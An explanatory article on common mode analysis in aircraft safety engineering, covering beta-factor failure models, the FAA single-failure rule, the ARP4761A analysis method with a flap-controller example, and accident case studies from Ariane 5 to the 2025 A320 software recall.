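# Common mode analysis: how engineers check whether redundant safeguards share a flaw

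## Why can a system with several backups still fail all at once?

Engineers use common mode analysis (CMA) when they assess the safety of civil aircraft. Designers protect an aircraft's vital functions with redundancy, which means providing more than one way to perform a function so that losing one does not lose the function. Each way is called a channel. For example, three flight computers that can each control the aircraft are three channels. This protection depends on the channels being independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. In a CMA, engineers look for reasons the channels might not be independent, such as an error in the specification that all three computers follow, or a mechanic making the same mistake on every channel during one night shift.

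CMA gives a qualitative, reasoned judgement about whether the channels are independent, not a probability. But the reason for doing it is numerical, as a small example shows.

### What independence is worth

Suppose an aircraft has three channels, any one of which is sufficient, and each fails with probability 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Safety engineers would draw this as a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted outcome at the top ("all three channels fail") and the events that could produce it underneath. The three channel failures meet at an AND gate, the point in the tree where the outcome above occurs only if all the events below it occur. If those events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

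0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or 1 in a billion per flight hour.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody gets this figure by testing. Engineers get it by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the channels are independent.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that strikes all three. Nuclear and process safety engineers handle this case with the beta-factor model. They split a channel's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ, and they treat the shared part as the loss of every channel at once. For m channels, of which one is enough:

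P(all fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]^m + βQ

With Q at 0.001 and β at 0.05, the independent term for three channels is a little under 1 in a billion. The shared term is 5 in 100,000, so the total is about the same, some 50,000 times higher than in the first calculation. In the fault tree, the shared cause is a separate branch that bypasses the AND gate and connects directly to the top.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
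|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 5.1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 5.0 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 5.0 in 100,000 |

The third channel lowers the total failure probability by less than 2%, and a fourth barely helps. To bring three channels back to about 1 in a billion, engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction to about one failure in a million.

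### Where the beta factor comes from

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published fuller procedures in 1988, including the beta-factor model in the form above. For a first pass through a plant, an analyst can use the procedures' deliberately pessimistic starting value of 0.1 for beta, then examine more closely whatever turns out to matter.

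Measured values are lower. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) uses a database of failures at US nuclear plants between 1997 and 2015, which contains 268 common cause events and about 7,493 independent failures. In 56 of the 268, the shared cause disabled every component in the group. The paper reports alpha factors, which are fractions of failure events, whereas beta is a fraction of one component's failures. About 2% of failure events in pairs of components disabled both, and 0.47% of those in groups of three disabled all three. Under the NRC's formulas, the figure for pairs corresponds to a beta of roughly 2 to 4%, depending on whether plants test the two components together or at staggered times. The equivalent alpha factor for pairs was higher in data from 1980 to 1995, at 4.7%.

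For a pair of components, 5% is a reasonable round number, though somewhat high on recent data. It is too pessimistic for three channels failing together, where recent counts imply between 0.5 and 1.4%. Even at 0.5%, the three channels in the example would fail together about 5 times in a million hours, thousands of times more often than the multiplication predicts.

The beta-factor model also has a known bias, because it assumes that a common cause event disables the whole group, when many real events disable only part of it. The NRC judged its results only slightly conservative for groups of up to three or four components, and conservative for larger groups. The flat right-hand column of the table therefore understates the benefit of a fourth channel. Ma and colleagues put the fraction of events that disable every member of the group at 0.25% for groups of four and 0.47% for groups of three,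 an improvement of less than a factor of two. Part of the 0.25% is an artefact of smoothing, since the plants recorded two complete failures in groups of four and the fitted curve gives nearly eleven. On the raw count, the fourth component would bring an improvement of between four and five times, which is still far short of a thousand.

One set of airline figures points in the same direction as the data on reactor pumps and valves. *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a set of course notes from the consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, compares theory with service experience for a civil airliner with three generator channels. Each channel failed on about 9.5 flights in 10,000. Cubing that rate gives a total loss of generation on fewer than 1 flight in a billion, but the real frequency was several hundred times higher. Hydraulic systems showed a similar gap. The consultancy does not name the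 aircraft, and some of the excess may come from failures that lay undetected until a maintenance check, but it attributes the gap mainly to common causes. A factor of several hundred is still much less than 50,000 and would correspond to a shared fraction below a tenth of a percent, so these generators seem to have done far better than the nuclear averages, though much worse than independent ones would.

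### Errors, faults and failures

A "shared cause" can be an error, a fault or a failure, which safety engineers treat as different things. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines two of these terms in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, also known as AC 25.1309-1B. An error is a mistake made by a person. It may be a slip by a pilot or mechanic, or a development error, which is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that is already present when the product enters service. A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended, whether it stops or misbehaves. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. The guidance does not define "fault", which engineers commonly use for the defect that an error leaves in the product.

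Suppose an engineer makes an error by writing the wrong altitude limit into a requirement. The programmers follow the requirement, so the code in all three flight computers contains the same fault. The failure comes when the aircraft climbs through that altitude and all three computers shut down together. They go wrong at the same moment because they run identical code on identical inputs. Worn bearings in three generators, by contrast, would probably give out on different days, which is what makes a backup useful.

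A system with several backups can fail all at once through a common mode failure, in which channels assumed to be independent fail in the same way because they share a flaw. This is one kind of common cause failure, the wider term for several channels failing through any single event or condition. The NRC breaks such events into a root cause and a coupling mechanism. If damp air disables two components in one room, the humidity is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling. At a US nuclear plant, the valves in redundant pump lines had motors too small to open them against the pressure of the running pumps. The root cause was the design error, and the coupling was that the valves were identical and faced the same conditions. Routine tests had not exposed the problem. Engineers can address either the root cause or the coupling, for example by drying the damp room or moving one of the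 components out of it.

In a cascading failure, by contrast, one channel fails independently, and its loss makes the next failure more likely. When a generator fails, the others carry its load, and most electrical components fail more often under heavier load. In the simple two-channel case described by R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, if the extra load multiplies the survivor's failure rate by some factor, the probability of losing both channels rises by the same factor. The consultancy classifies cascades as common cause failures, but the NRC treats them separately because an analyst can usually trace the chain from one component to the next and model it directly.

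### The single-failure rule

The US rule for large aircraft, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, requires that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, which corresponds to a probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. The European counterpart is CS 25.1309, and the FAA has harmonized its severity classes and probability terms with the European guidance.

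The one-in-a-billion limit dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed there were no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted essentially the same approach in 1982.

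Even if a calculation meets the required probability, designers must assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and the result must not be catastrophic. The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, so such a set must not be catastrophic either.

A manufacturer's fault tree may put the probability of losing all three channels at 1 in a billion. But until the manufacturer has shown that the channels are independent, losing all three counts as a single failure under the FAA's definition, and a single failure with a catastrophic result breaks the rule whatever its calculated probability. The FAA wants an assessment of errors in specification, design, implementation, installation, operation, maintenance and manufacturing that could produce common mode failures. It also requires that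 no common cause defeat both a component and the provisions that contain its failure.

Applicants have to document "adequate" independence, which leaves room for engineering judgement. They may propose other ways of complying with the regulation, because the circular is only guidance. They may also set aside a failure mode if it is so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude it would not occur, but the FAA does not allow them to support that argument with probability calculations.

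### Three searches for a shared cause

Manufacturers make the case for independence through common cause analysis, which includes CMA. In another part, zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and ask what each piece of equipment could do to its neighbours, and what mistakes an installer or mechanic might make there. They look for problems such as a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto the wiring of two channels. Particular risk analysis covers events from outside the systems concerned, such as fire, bird strike, lightning or a burst tyre. If a rotor breaks apart, the fragments may cut the hydraulic lines of more than one channel, so the engineers trace where the fragments could go.

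Both of those depend largely on where equipment is located. Moving two channels to opposite sides of the aircraft solves many of these problems, but it doesn't remove a mistake present in both channels. Engineers use common mode analysis (CMA) to look for such mistakes. The FAA describes its purpose as confirming that events the safety assessment considered in combination are independent, as assumed. In a fault tree, these are the events under an AND gate. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates mention a typical case, in which incorrectly rigged microswitches in both channels of a stall recovery system triggered it just after take-off on a test flight.

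The standard description of all three analyses is ARP4761, a recommended practice from the engineering body SAE International. In the early 1990s, aircraft systems were quickly becoming digital and more complicated. Eric Peterson, a safety engineer at the FAA, recalled in Aerospace America that manufacturers were all using different techniques, which made it hard to check that each aircraft met the same safety objectives. On the FAA's recommendation, SAE formed a committee in 1992, which issued ARP4761 in December 1996 alongside ARP4754, a companion on the development process. The revised edition, ARP4761A, *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*, came out on 20 December 2023 with a European equivalent, ED-135. The FAA accepts the methods of ARP4761 as valid when manufacturers apply them correctly, but does not require them. SAE excludes security threats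 from the document, so its guidance covers accidents and honest mistakes but not an attacker trying to make the channels fail together.

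## How is a common mode analysis carried out?

In the CMA method set out in Appendix M of ARP4761A, engineers list every place where the safety assessment assumes independence, then list the ways in which parts of the particular aircraft could share a flaw. They check each assumption against each possible flaw and record what they find. If a shared flaw could invalidate an assumption, they must either show why the design can tolerate it or change the design. They do this first on a preliminary design, when changes are still cheap, and again on the finished one.

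### Listing the assumptions

Each entry on the first list is an independence principle, an assumption that a safety claim depends on, which is that two or more elements are independent. An example is "The flap system's alerts must be independent of the function that moves the flaps." Engineers write these principles to support claims about catastrophic failure conditions and hazardous ones, the next most severe class.

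Many principles come from the AND gates of the fault tree. Engineers also work from minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are just enough to cause the outcome at the top of the tree. Suppose a system stops if both its computers fail, or if the one power supply that feeds them fails. Its minimal cut sets are {computer A, computer B} and {power supply}. Losing the power supply alone stops the system, so if that outcome is catastrophic, the design breaks the single-failure rule. The pair of computers is acceptable only if nothing can disable both at once, and that condition becomes an independence principle.

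In a realistic system the list gets long. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024), in *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace*, compared two possible flight control designs, one with two control computers and one with three. Their software extracted every pair of failure events that appears together in a minimal cut set, since each such pair needs an independence requirement. The two-computer design produced 657 requirements and the three-computer design 1,607. The number of pairs whose joint loss would be enough to cause the system failure was similar in both designs, at 628 and 601, so all of the growth was in pairs that appear only in larger cut sets. The third computer removed two single failures that could have been catastrophic, but it added 950 independence assumptions to check.

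Engineers therefore have to decide what to examine most closely. Klim and Balazinski (2007), in *Methodology for the Common Mode Analysis*, called the analysis extremely complex in practice and proposed sorting all AND gates into four categories, each with its own depth of analysis. Lanzani and colleagues rank pairs by the size of the smallest cut set that contains them, so the pairs that could cause the failure by themselves come first.

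### Asking what the channels share

The appendix contains a general questionnaire about shared causes, which each project adapts. For example, an aircraft that takes off vertically using electric rotors raises questions about batteries and motor controllers that an airliner may not. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2025), a notice from the European aviation standards body, announced separate CMA guidance for the lift and thrust systems of such aircraft.

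The questions below show the range, using two flight computers as the example. They build on the causes the FAA lists and on a checklist in *Independence Requirement Analysis for Common-Mode Analysis of Aircraft System Safety* (Ruan, Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The wording is not SAE's.

| Area | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Do both computers follow the same specification? If a limit in it were wrong, would both go wrong together? |
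| Design | Do they use the same type of processor or the same software library? Do they depend on one source of power, cooling or sensor data? |
| Manufacturing | Did one supplier build both, with the same procedure or from the same batch of parts? |
| Installation | Could an installer make the same wiring or rigging mistake on both, and would a later check reveal it? |
| Maintenance | Does one mechanic service both on the same shift, with the same instructions and tools? |
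| Environment | Could heat, vibration, grit or electromagnetic interference affect both at once? |

A "yes" is not automatically a defect, since two computers may come from the same factory. The engineers record how the shared cause could affect the aircraft and what in the design would limit the damage. If they conclude that no shared cause threatens the principle, they file the design documents supporting this. Otherwise, according to Ruan and colleagues, they change the architecture or improve manufacturing quality. Kazula (2024) applied CMA and the two other common cause analyses to the air supply of a fuel-cell aircraft engine, and the results led to design adjustments for functional independence, heat transfer and damage from foreign objects.

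### Preventing errors and surviving them

Appendix M covers causes of every kind but gives little detail on development errors. Manufacturers complained that the authorities applied different criteria to these errors, which made it slow to get one country's approval recognized in another. Specialists from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities met between February 2022 and April 2025 to agree on an approach, which they set out in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*.

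The recurring argument was about whether careful development is enough. Some held that serious errors become unlikely enough to accept if a manufacturer follows a disciplined process of reviews, traceable requirements and tests. Others held that the design itself has to survive an error that nobody found. The authorities require both error minimization, which means reducing the likelihood that errors remain in the certified design, and error tolerance, which is the design's ability to avoid catastrophe when an undiscovered error takes effect. They argue that tolerance protects against unknowns. Reviewers can remove only the errors they notice, and exhaustive testing of a complex system is impossible or impractical.

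ARP4761A distinguishes four kinds of independence, which the Certification Management Team matched to these two aims:

- Process independence separates the people who do the work from those who check it, as when someone other than the author reviews a requirement. It supports minimization.
- Item development independence means developing two items, such as two software packages, differently enough that one mistake is unlikely to end up in both. It provides tolerance.
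- Functional independence means that two elements do different things and so follow different requirements. It also provides tolerance.
- Physical independence, such as distance between two channels, generally has no bearing on development errors.

Engineers can easily overstate functional independence. For example, writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram does not make the two versions independent, because both specify the same behaviour and share any mistake in it. The authorities prefer backups that behave differently from the primary function, ideally in a simpler way and with fewer sensors.

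They also recommend building in tolerance at as high a level of the design as possible. Suppose both halves of a controller run the same source code, translated into machine instructions by two different compilers. An error in one compiler affects only one half, but a mistake in the source code affects both. Writing the code twice would help against coding mistakes, but a wrong requirement would still affect both versions. A backup with a different function, or a monitor of the whole system's behaviour, covers more kinds of error.

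Monitors are especially useful for control laws, the formulas that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, because it is hard to write two different high-level specifications for these laws. But a monitor is of little use if the error it should catch can also disable the monitor or its response.

### A flap controller, line by line

The authorities illustrate this with an invented controller for flaps, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. It has a command lane, which orders the flap motor to run, and a monitor lane, which must enable the motor. Releasing the flap brakes also requires a command from one lane and an enabling signal from the other. Losing the flaps without warning to the crew is one of the catastrophic failure conditions.

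For this condition, the engineers draw an error fault tree, which has development errors at the bottom and no probabilities. The top gate is an AND gate because the condition occurs only if both the flaps and the warning fail. The engineers number the combinations of errors that come out of such trees and enter them in a worksheet. Each row lists the independence principle, the weak point, the possible effect on the aircraft, the source of error, and the engineers' judgement of the design's tolerance.

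Set 37 pairs a software error in the command lane, which stops the brakes from releasing, with a software error in the monitor lane, which stops the controller from reporting the fault. The lanes count as independent enough because their software performs different functions under different requirements, each package has its own development process and documentation, and the two run on different processors. This judgment does not cover errors in the higher-level specification of the functions, which have a separate row, and the authorities note that a full assessment would also examine any development tools, libraries or models the two packages share.

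Set 105 concerns a different catastrophic condition, in which the controller sends wrong flap position data to the aircraft's primary flight controls. Both lanes use an identical input/output chip, so one design error in the chip could corrupt both outputs in the same way. The engineers accept this too, although the chips are not independent, because the position data carries a checksum, a number calculated from the data. The flight control system can use it to detect the corruption, discard the value and use a safe default. But a checksum only reveals changes made after it is calculated. If the software had already calculated the wrong position, the checksum would match it, and some other protection would have to catch the error.

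Set 47 combines the loss of the monitor lane's brake-release signal with the loss of the monitor that should notice unresponsive flaps. Both depend on the monitor lane's processor. One error in that processor could stop the flaps and prevent the warning, and nothing else in the proposed design would prevent the catastrophe. The engineers send the design back for changes, which might include moving the flap monitor to a different type of processor.

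In an ordinary probability calculation, the three sets would look alike because each has two events under an AND gate, with probabilities to multiply. The engineers can tell the sets apart only by asking what the two events in each have in common. The authorities add that their entries illustrate the reasoning and do not set policy on what a real manufacturer may do.

### Where the method depends on judgement

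The Certification Management Team describes assessing error tolerance as inherently subjective. The four authorities agreed on the rules, terms and steps, but did not think they could fully harmonize their verdicts without becoming too prescriptive. They offer considerations rather than definite pass/fail criteria, and urge manufacturers to involve the certifying authority early, before a disagreement forces a late redesign.

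The level of detail also matters. If an engineer draws a single box labelled "flight control computing", the analysis may not show that one error could disable both the normal control mode and the function that switches to the backup mode. The authorities want control laws, monitors and the logic that detects whether the aircraft is on the ground to appear separately. With too much detail, though, an engineer may examine each filter and limiter in the control laws on its own, find each one simple and apparently free of errors, and miss a mistake in how they interact. The identical chips in set 105 could have appeared as one event or as two. The verdict would have been the same either way, but only because someone recognized that the chips were identical.

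The authorities expect engineers to add a bottom-up search, starting from the components, to the top-down one, particularly for shared resources. This should catch some of what a badly drawn fault tree hides, though the same engineers may overlook the same things in both searches.

The authorities do not allow probabilities to be assigned to development errors in error fault trees, and Lanzani and colleagues report that industry does not assign them to common modes because finding them is impractical. This avoids invented precision but leaves a gap in the safety argument. The earlier three-channel example needed a shared fraction of about one in a million. A CMA can give good reasons to believe that the channels share little, but it cannot show that the fraction is that low.

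The authorities think full or nearly full protection is possible for systems with comparatively simple functions, but perhaps not for fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They ask manufacturers to minimize the areas where a single error could still be catastrophic. They compare this with how they treat physical hazards. For example, a fragment from one engine may be able to hit another, and moving a system away from one danger may bring it closer to a second. In such cases, regulators accept a design that takes all practical precautions.

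This is more lenient than the single-failure rule appears to be, since the rule makes no exception for failures that are impractical to prevent. The authorities note that existing guidance does not explicitly address the consequences of single development errors. Their answer keeps the objective demanding but leaves room to negotiate what counts as practical.

Each added monitor or backup is also another thing that engineers can get wrong. The authorities expect each error to have smaller consequences in a more tolerant design, and argue that the added complexity is modest compared with that of a system such as fly-by-wire. This seems reasonable for a simple monitor but less so for an elaborate one, so the authorities also require manufacturers to assess the additions for shared errors.

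### Justifying the errors that remain

Residual exposure is the set of shared errors that a finished design still has no protection against. Manufacturers have to identify it, explain why further protection was impractical, and justify leaving it in place. They may cite service history, simplicity, extra testing or crew action, but the Certification Management Team does not count any of these as error tolerance.

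Service history and testing are evidence that an error is probably absent, but they don't contain an error that is present. The worksheet for the flap controller includes a standard data protocol, which the engineers justify by its long and largely trouble-free use on another aircraft. This argument works best for a widely used component doing the same job in similar conditions, and the authorities would not normally accept it for a whole system. An error may appear only under a rare combination of inputs, which may first occur on a new aircraft. Extensive testing can uncover such combinations, especially when engineers test the systems together, but it counts as error minimization.

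Simplicity can support a stronger argument if engineers can analyse and test every foreseeable condition. In the example, the sensors that measure the flap lever's position have no error tolerance, but the engineers accept them because they are simple enough to test fully. The authorities insist that manufacturers demonstrate simplicity and warn them not to achieve it by splitting a complex system into small pieces.

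Crew action is different because a pilot might contain the effects of an error, but this is difficult to prove in advance. Engineers need a defined scenario to validate a crew response, and they cannot define one for an error they have not discovered. If they knew the scenario well enough to train crews for it, they could usually protect against it better in the design. Many flight control failures also develop too fast for a pilot to correct, particularly near the ground. The authorities therefore accept crew action only in a few thoroughly validated cases.

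### Can software do the searching?

Ruan and colleagues argue that fault trees are poorly suited to finding shared flaws. AND gates occur at many levels of a complex tree, so an analyst who inspects them by eye is likely to miss some. Minimal cut sets list every combination of basic events, but there may be very many of them, and they omit the intermediate events higher up the tree. Engineers also have to revise the tree and the analysis whenever the design changes.

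Their alternative starts from a model of the system in AADL, a language for describing hardware and software architectures. The engineers add information to the model about how faults spread, and a program converts this into a table of which components can pass faults to which others. The program finds the points, corresponding to AND gates, where a fault continues only if it arrives along two paths. It traces both paths back to their origin and compares the components on one with those on the other. If two components have the same type, or the same label for something like power supply or manufacturer, the program flags the pair for the engineers to check against the questionnaire.

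The researchers tried this on one flight computer, with 13 components and interfaces, and compared the results with a fault-tree analysis. They report that both methods produced the same eight independence requirements. One of the eight is doubtful, because their discussion concludes that the pair concerned needs no requirement. The agreement suggests that the program can reproduce a conventional analysis of a small system. It does not show that the program finds combinations that fault trees miss, since it found none. The fault tree had only two AND gates, so an analyst had little opportunity to overlook one. It also came from the same AADL model, so both analyses would have missed any fault path that the model left out.

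The more convincing advantage is that engineers can rerun the search after each design change to keep the analysis up to date. Fritz (2009), in *System Dependency Analysis as a Common Cause Search Engine*, had already proposed searching a system model for critical combinations of failures, using a flight control system with four redundant channels as an example.

Even with automation, engineers must decide what counts as a shared cause. The labels in the case study by Ruan and colleagues cover power supply, module and manufacturer but not shared requirements, so two dissimilar components built to the same wrong requirement might go unnoticed. Lanzani and colleagues use a different shortcut and assume that components with different functions have no inherent reason to fail together. They intend this only as an early indication, and they look for shared resources in a separate step. Used alone,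 the shortcut would have made set 47 look safer than it is, because the brake-release signal and the flap monitor have different functions but run on the same processor.

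## What has defeated redundancy in practice, and does building channels differently help?

Accident and incident investigations provide examples for most areas of the CMA questionnaire. The starkest involve identical software, and Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) describe several in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*.

### Identical software

Ariane 5, a European space launcher, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the first failed. The official inquiry found that the software had tried to convert a number that was too large for the integer format (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). Nothing protected this conversion, and the specification required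 a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one stopped moments later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The number belonged to a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which kept running after lift-off so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need it then. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was wrong for one of them on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

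The designers knew that the two units shared their software. The relevant CMA question is what would happen to both units if a limit in the specification were wrong. Lions blamed a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down a suspect unit makes sense after a random failure, because the other one is probably healthy, but on Ariane 5 this rule switched off two units that had nothing physically wrong with them. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. A second program by another team might have avoided the overflow, but the same specification would also have made it shut down after any error of its own.

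A similar sequence disabled all three primary flight computers of China Airlines flight CI202, an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei on 14 June 2020 with 87 people on board. Each computer has a command lane, which calculates orders for the control surfaces, and a monitor lane, which checks them. According to the Taiwanese investigators' findings, reproduced by the aviation accident database ASN, the two lanes of each computer were running unusually far out of step. The pilot was pressing the rudder pedals as the computers changed to their ground mode, and the lanes' rudder orders differed by more than the monitor allowed. The first computer failed, control passed to the second and then the third, and both failed in the same way. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

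Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, classes this as a well-known computer science problem in which parts of a system receive conflicting information and cannot agree. Here, the two lanes had read different values of the same input. For CMA, the design questions are whether all three computers use the same monitor and whether one landing could trip it in all of them. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software had completed more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another event of this type, so its service history contained no warning.

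They also describe a failure at NATS, the British air traffic control company, where a hidden software fault shut down the main flight server and then its identical standby. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. In a military aircraft, every computer failed at Mach 1 and restarted while the aircraft coasted on, without the pilot noticing. Restarting helped because the trigger lasted only a moment. It was not an option for Ariane 5, whose units could not easily recalculate their attitude in flight.

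### Maintenance, parts and sensors

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau. Mechanics had replaced a detector in the oil system of each engine and left the rubber seals off all three. The oil leaked out in flight. The crew shut down one engine as a precaution and turned back, and then the other two failed. The plane glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine and landed using it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the engine failures to the missing seals and to mechanics who had not followed the proper procedure.

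The three engines shared no fault until that night's maintenance. The questionnaire includes a question about whether the same people, shift and instructions serve every channel. An airline can break this coupling cheaply by servicing the engines on different days, so that a mistake shows up on one engine while the others are still sound. Eastern had also had warnings from earlier flights that lost oil through the same kind of mistake.

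Early in the service life of the Airbus A320, the air conditioning failed on one aircraft and both of its elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll, stopped working. They came from a batch containing a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The aircraft's spoiler and elevator computers (SECs), which come from a different manufacturer and use different processors, took over as the designers had intended. Ashmore and colleagues give this as the only such case in the A320's first 1.5 million flight hours, up to December 1992. In CMA terms, the batch is a manufacturing question and the cooling is a design question, so an engineer who asked only one of them could have missed the danger.

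Redundant sensors also require a computer to choose which readings to use. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao, froze at nearly the same angle. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers compared the three readings and rejected the one that differed, which was correct. They then used the false readings and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and it landed safely after they switched off part of the air data system. Majority voting protects against one bad sensor but makes things worse when two fail together, so engineers who check whether ice could affect several sensors at once also have to consider how the voting would respond.

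One faulty data source can defeat redundancy if every computer handles its data badly. In October 2008, one of the three air data units on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack readings. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, summarizes the Australian investigators' finding that a limitation in the flight computer software let two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart trigger a nose-down command. The descent injured more than 100 people. The other two air data units did not prevent this because the weakness was in how the computers processed the data.

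### Was the A320 recall of 2025 about a common mode failure?

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without a command from the pilots. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which identified one of the two ELACs as the cause. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The Air Current published parts of the alert to airlines, which concerned one ELAC model running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move by itself far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

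The action covered about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only a return to the previous software, but Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 1,000 older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to SIDC.

High-energy particles regularly flip single bits in aircraft electronics, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that redundancy is the main protection, because a particle strikes one channel and the others still have the right answer. He guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection in the software itself.

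The cause has not been established. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, describes the ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor" and the investigation as ongoing. SIDC notes that no solar particle storm was under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, places the event at a probable switchover between the two ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing the two companies rely on that notice to dispute the radiation explanation. But the notice gives only the likely moment of the upset, and a computer with corrupted data might itself have prompted the switchover.

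On the evidence so far, this was not a common mode failure. Investigators have named one faulty ELAC, and nobody has reported that the second failed in the same way. Thousands of aircraft shared a development error, but they are not backups for one another in flight. The single-failure rule describes the danger better. If one flipped bit could move the elevator far enough to break the aircraft, that alone would be enough for a catastrophe, however many healthy computers remained.

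A common mode failure was still conceivable. During the solar storm of 11 November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level, and SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 bit errors per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory. Two ELACs with the same weak software would both have been more likely to fail during those hours.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

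These cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because investigators study them only after something has gone wrong and the list omits the many flights on which a backup took over. CI202's single event in 8.7 million flight cycles is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 350 million cycles to one in 1.6 million. That range is also subject to selection bias, since nobody would have picked out this software if it had kept working. The nuclear data behind the beta factor include both independent and shared failures, but they mainly describe hardware.

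John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment on N-version programming in 1986, as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system compares or votes on the results. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

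Most of the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Programmers do not have to copy from each other for this to happen. Some inputs are simply harder to handle correctly. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. For two teams working entirely separately, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is

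P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates leaves out the variance in difficulty between inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on any one of them, and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Multiplying those rates gives a double failure on 1 input in a million, but the true figure is 1 in 10,000.

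The experiment also provides the best argument for diversity. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million. If three of the 27 programs are picked at random and the vote fails whenever at least two of them fail on the same input, Knight and Leveson's counts imply an average of about 37 failures per million. That is about 19 times fewer than for a single program, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 per million. Any one of the six flawless programs would have done better still without voting, but all 27 had passed the acceptance tests, so a project could not have used those tests to identify a flawless one.

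It is uncertain how far this applies to aircraft. Ashmore and colleagues object that the programmers were students and did not follow a rigorous aviation process. They raise the same objection to a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. That study found more diversity between programs in different languages, because some mistakes are easier to make in one language than in another. It also found that multiple versions help less as the individual versions become more reliable. This is discouraging for aviation, whose software is already far more reliable than one failure in a thousand.

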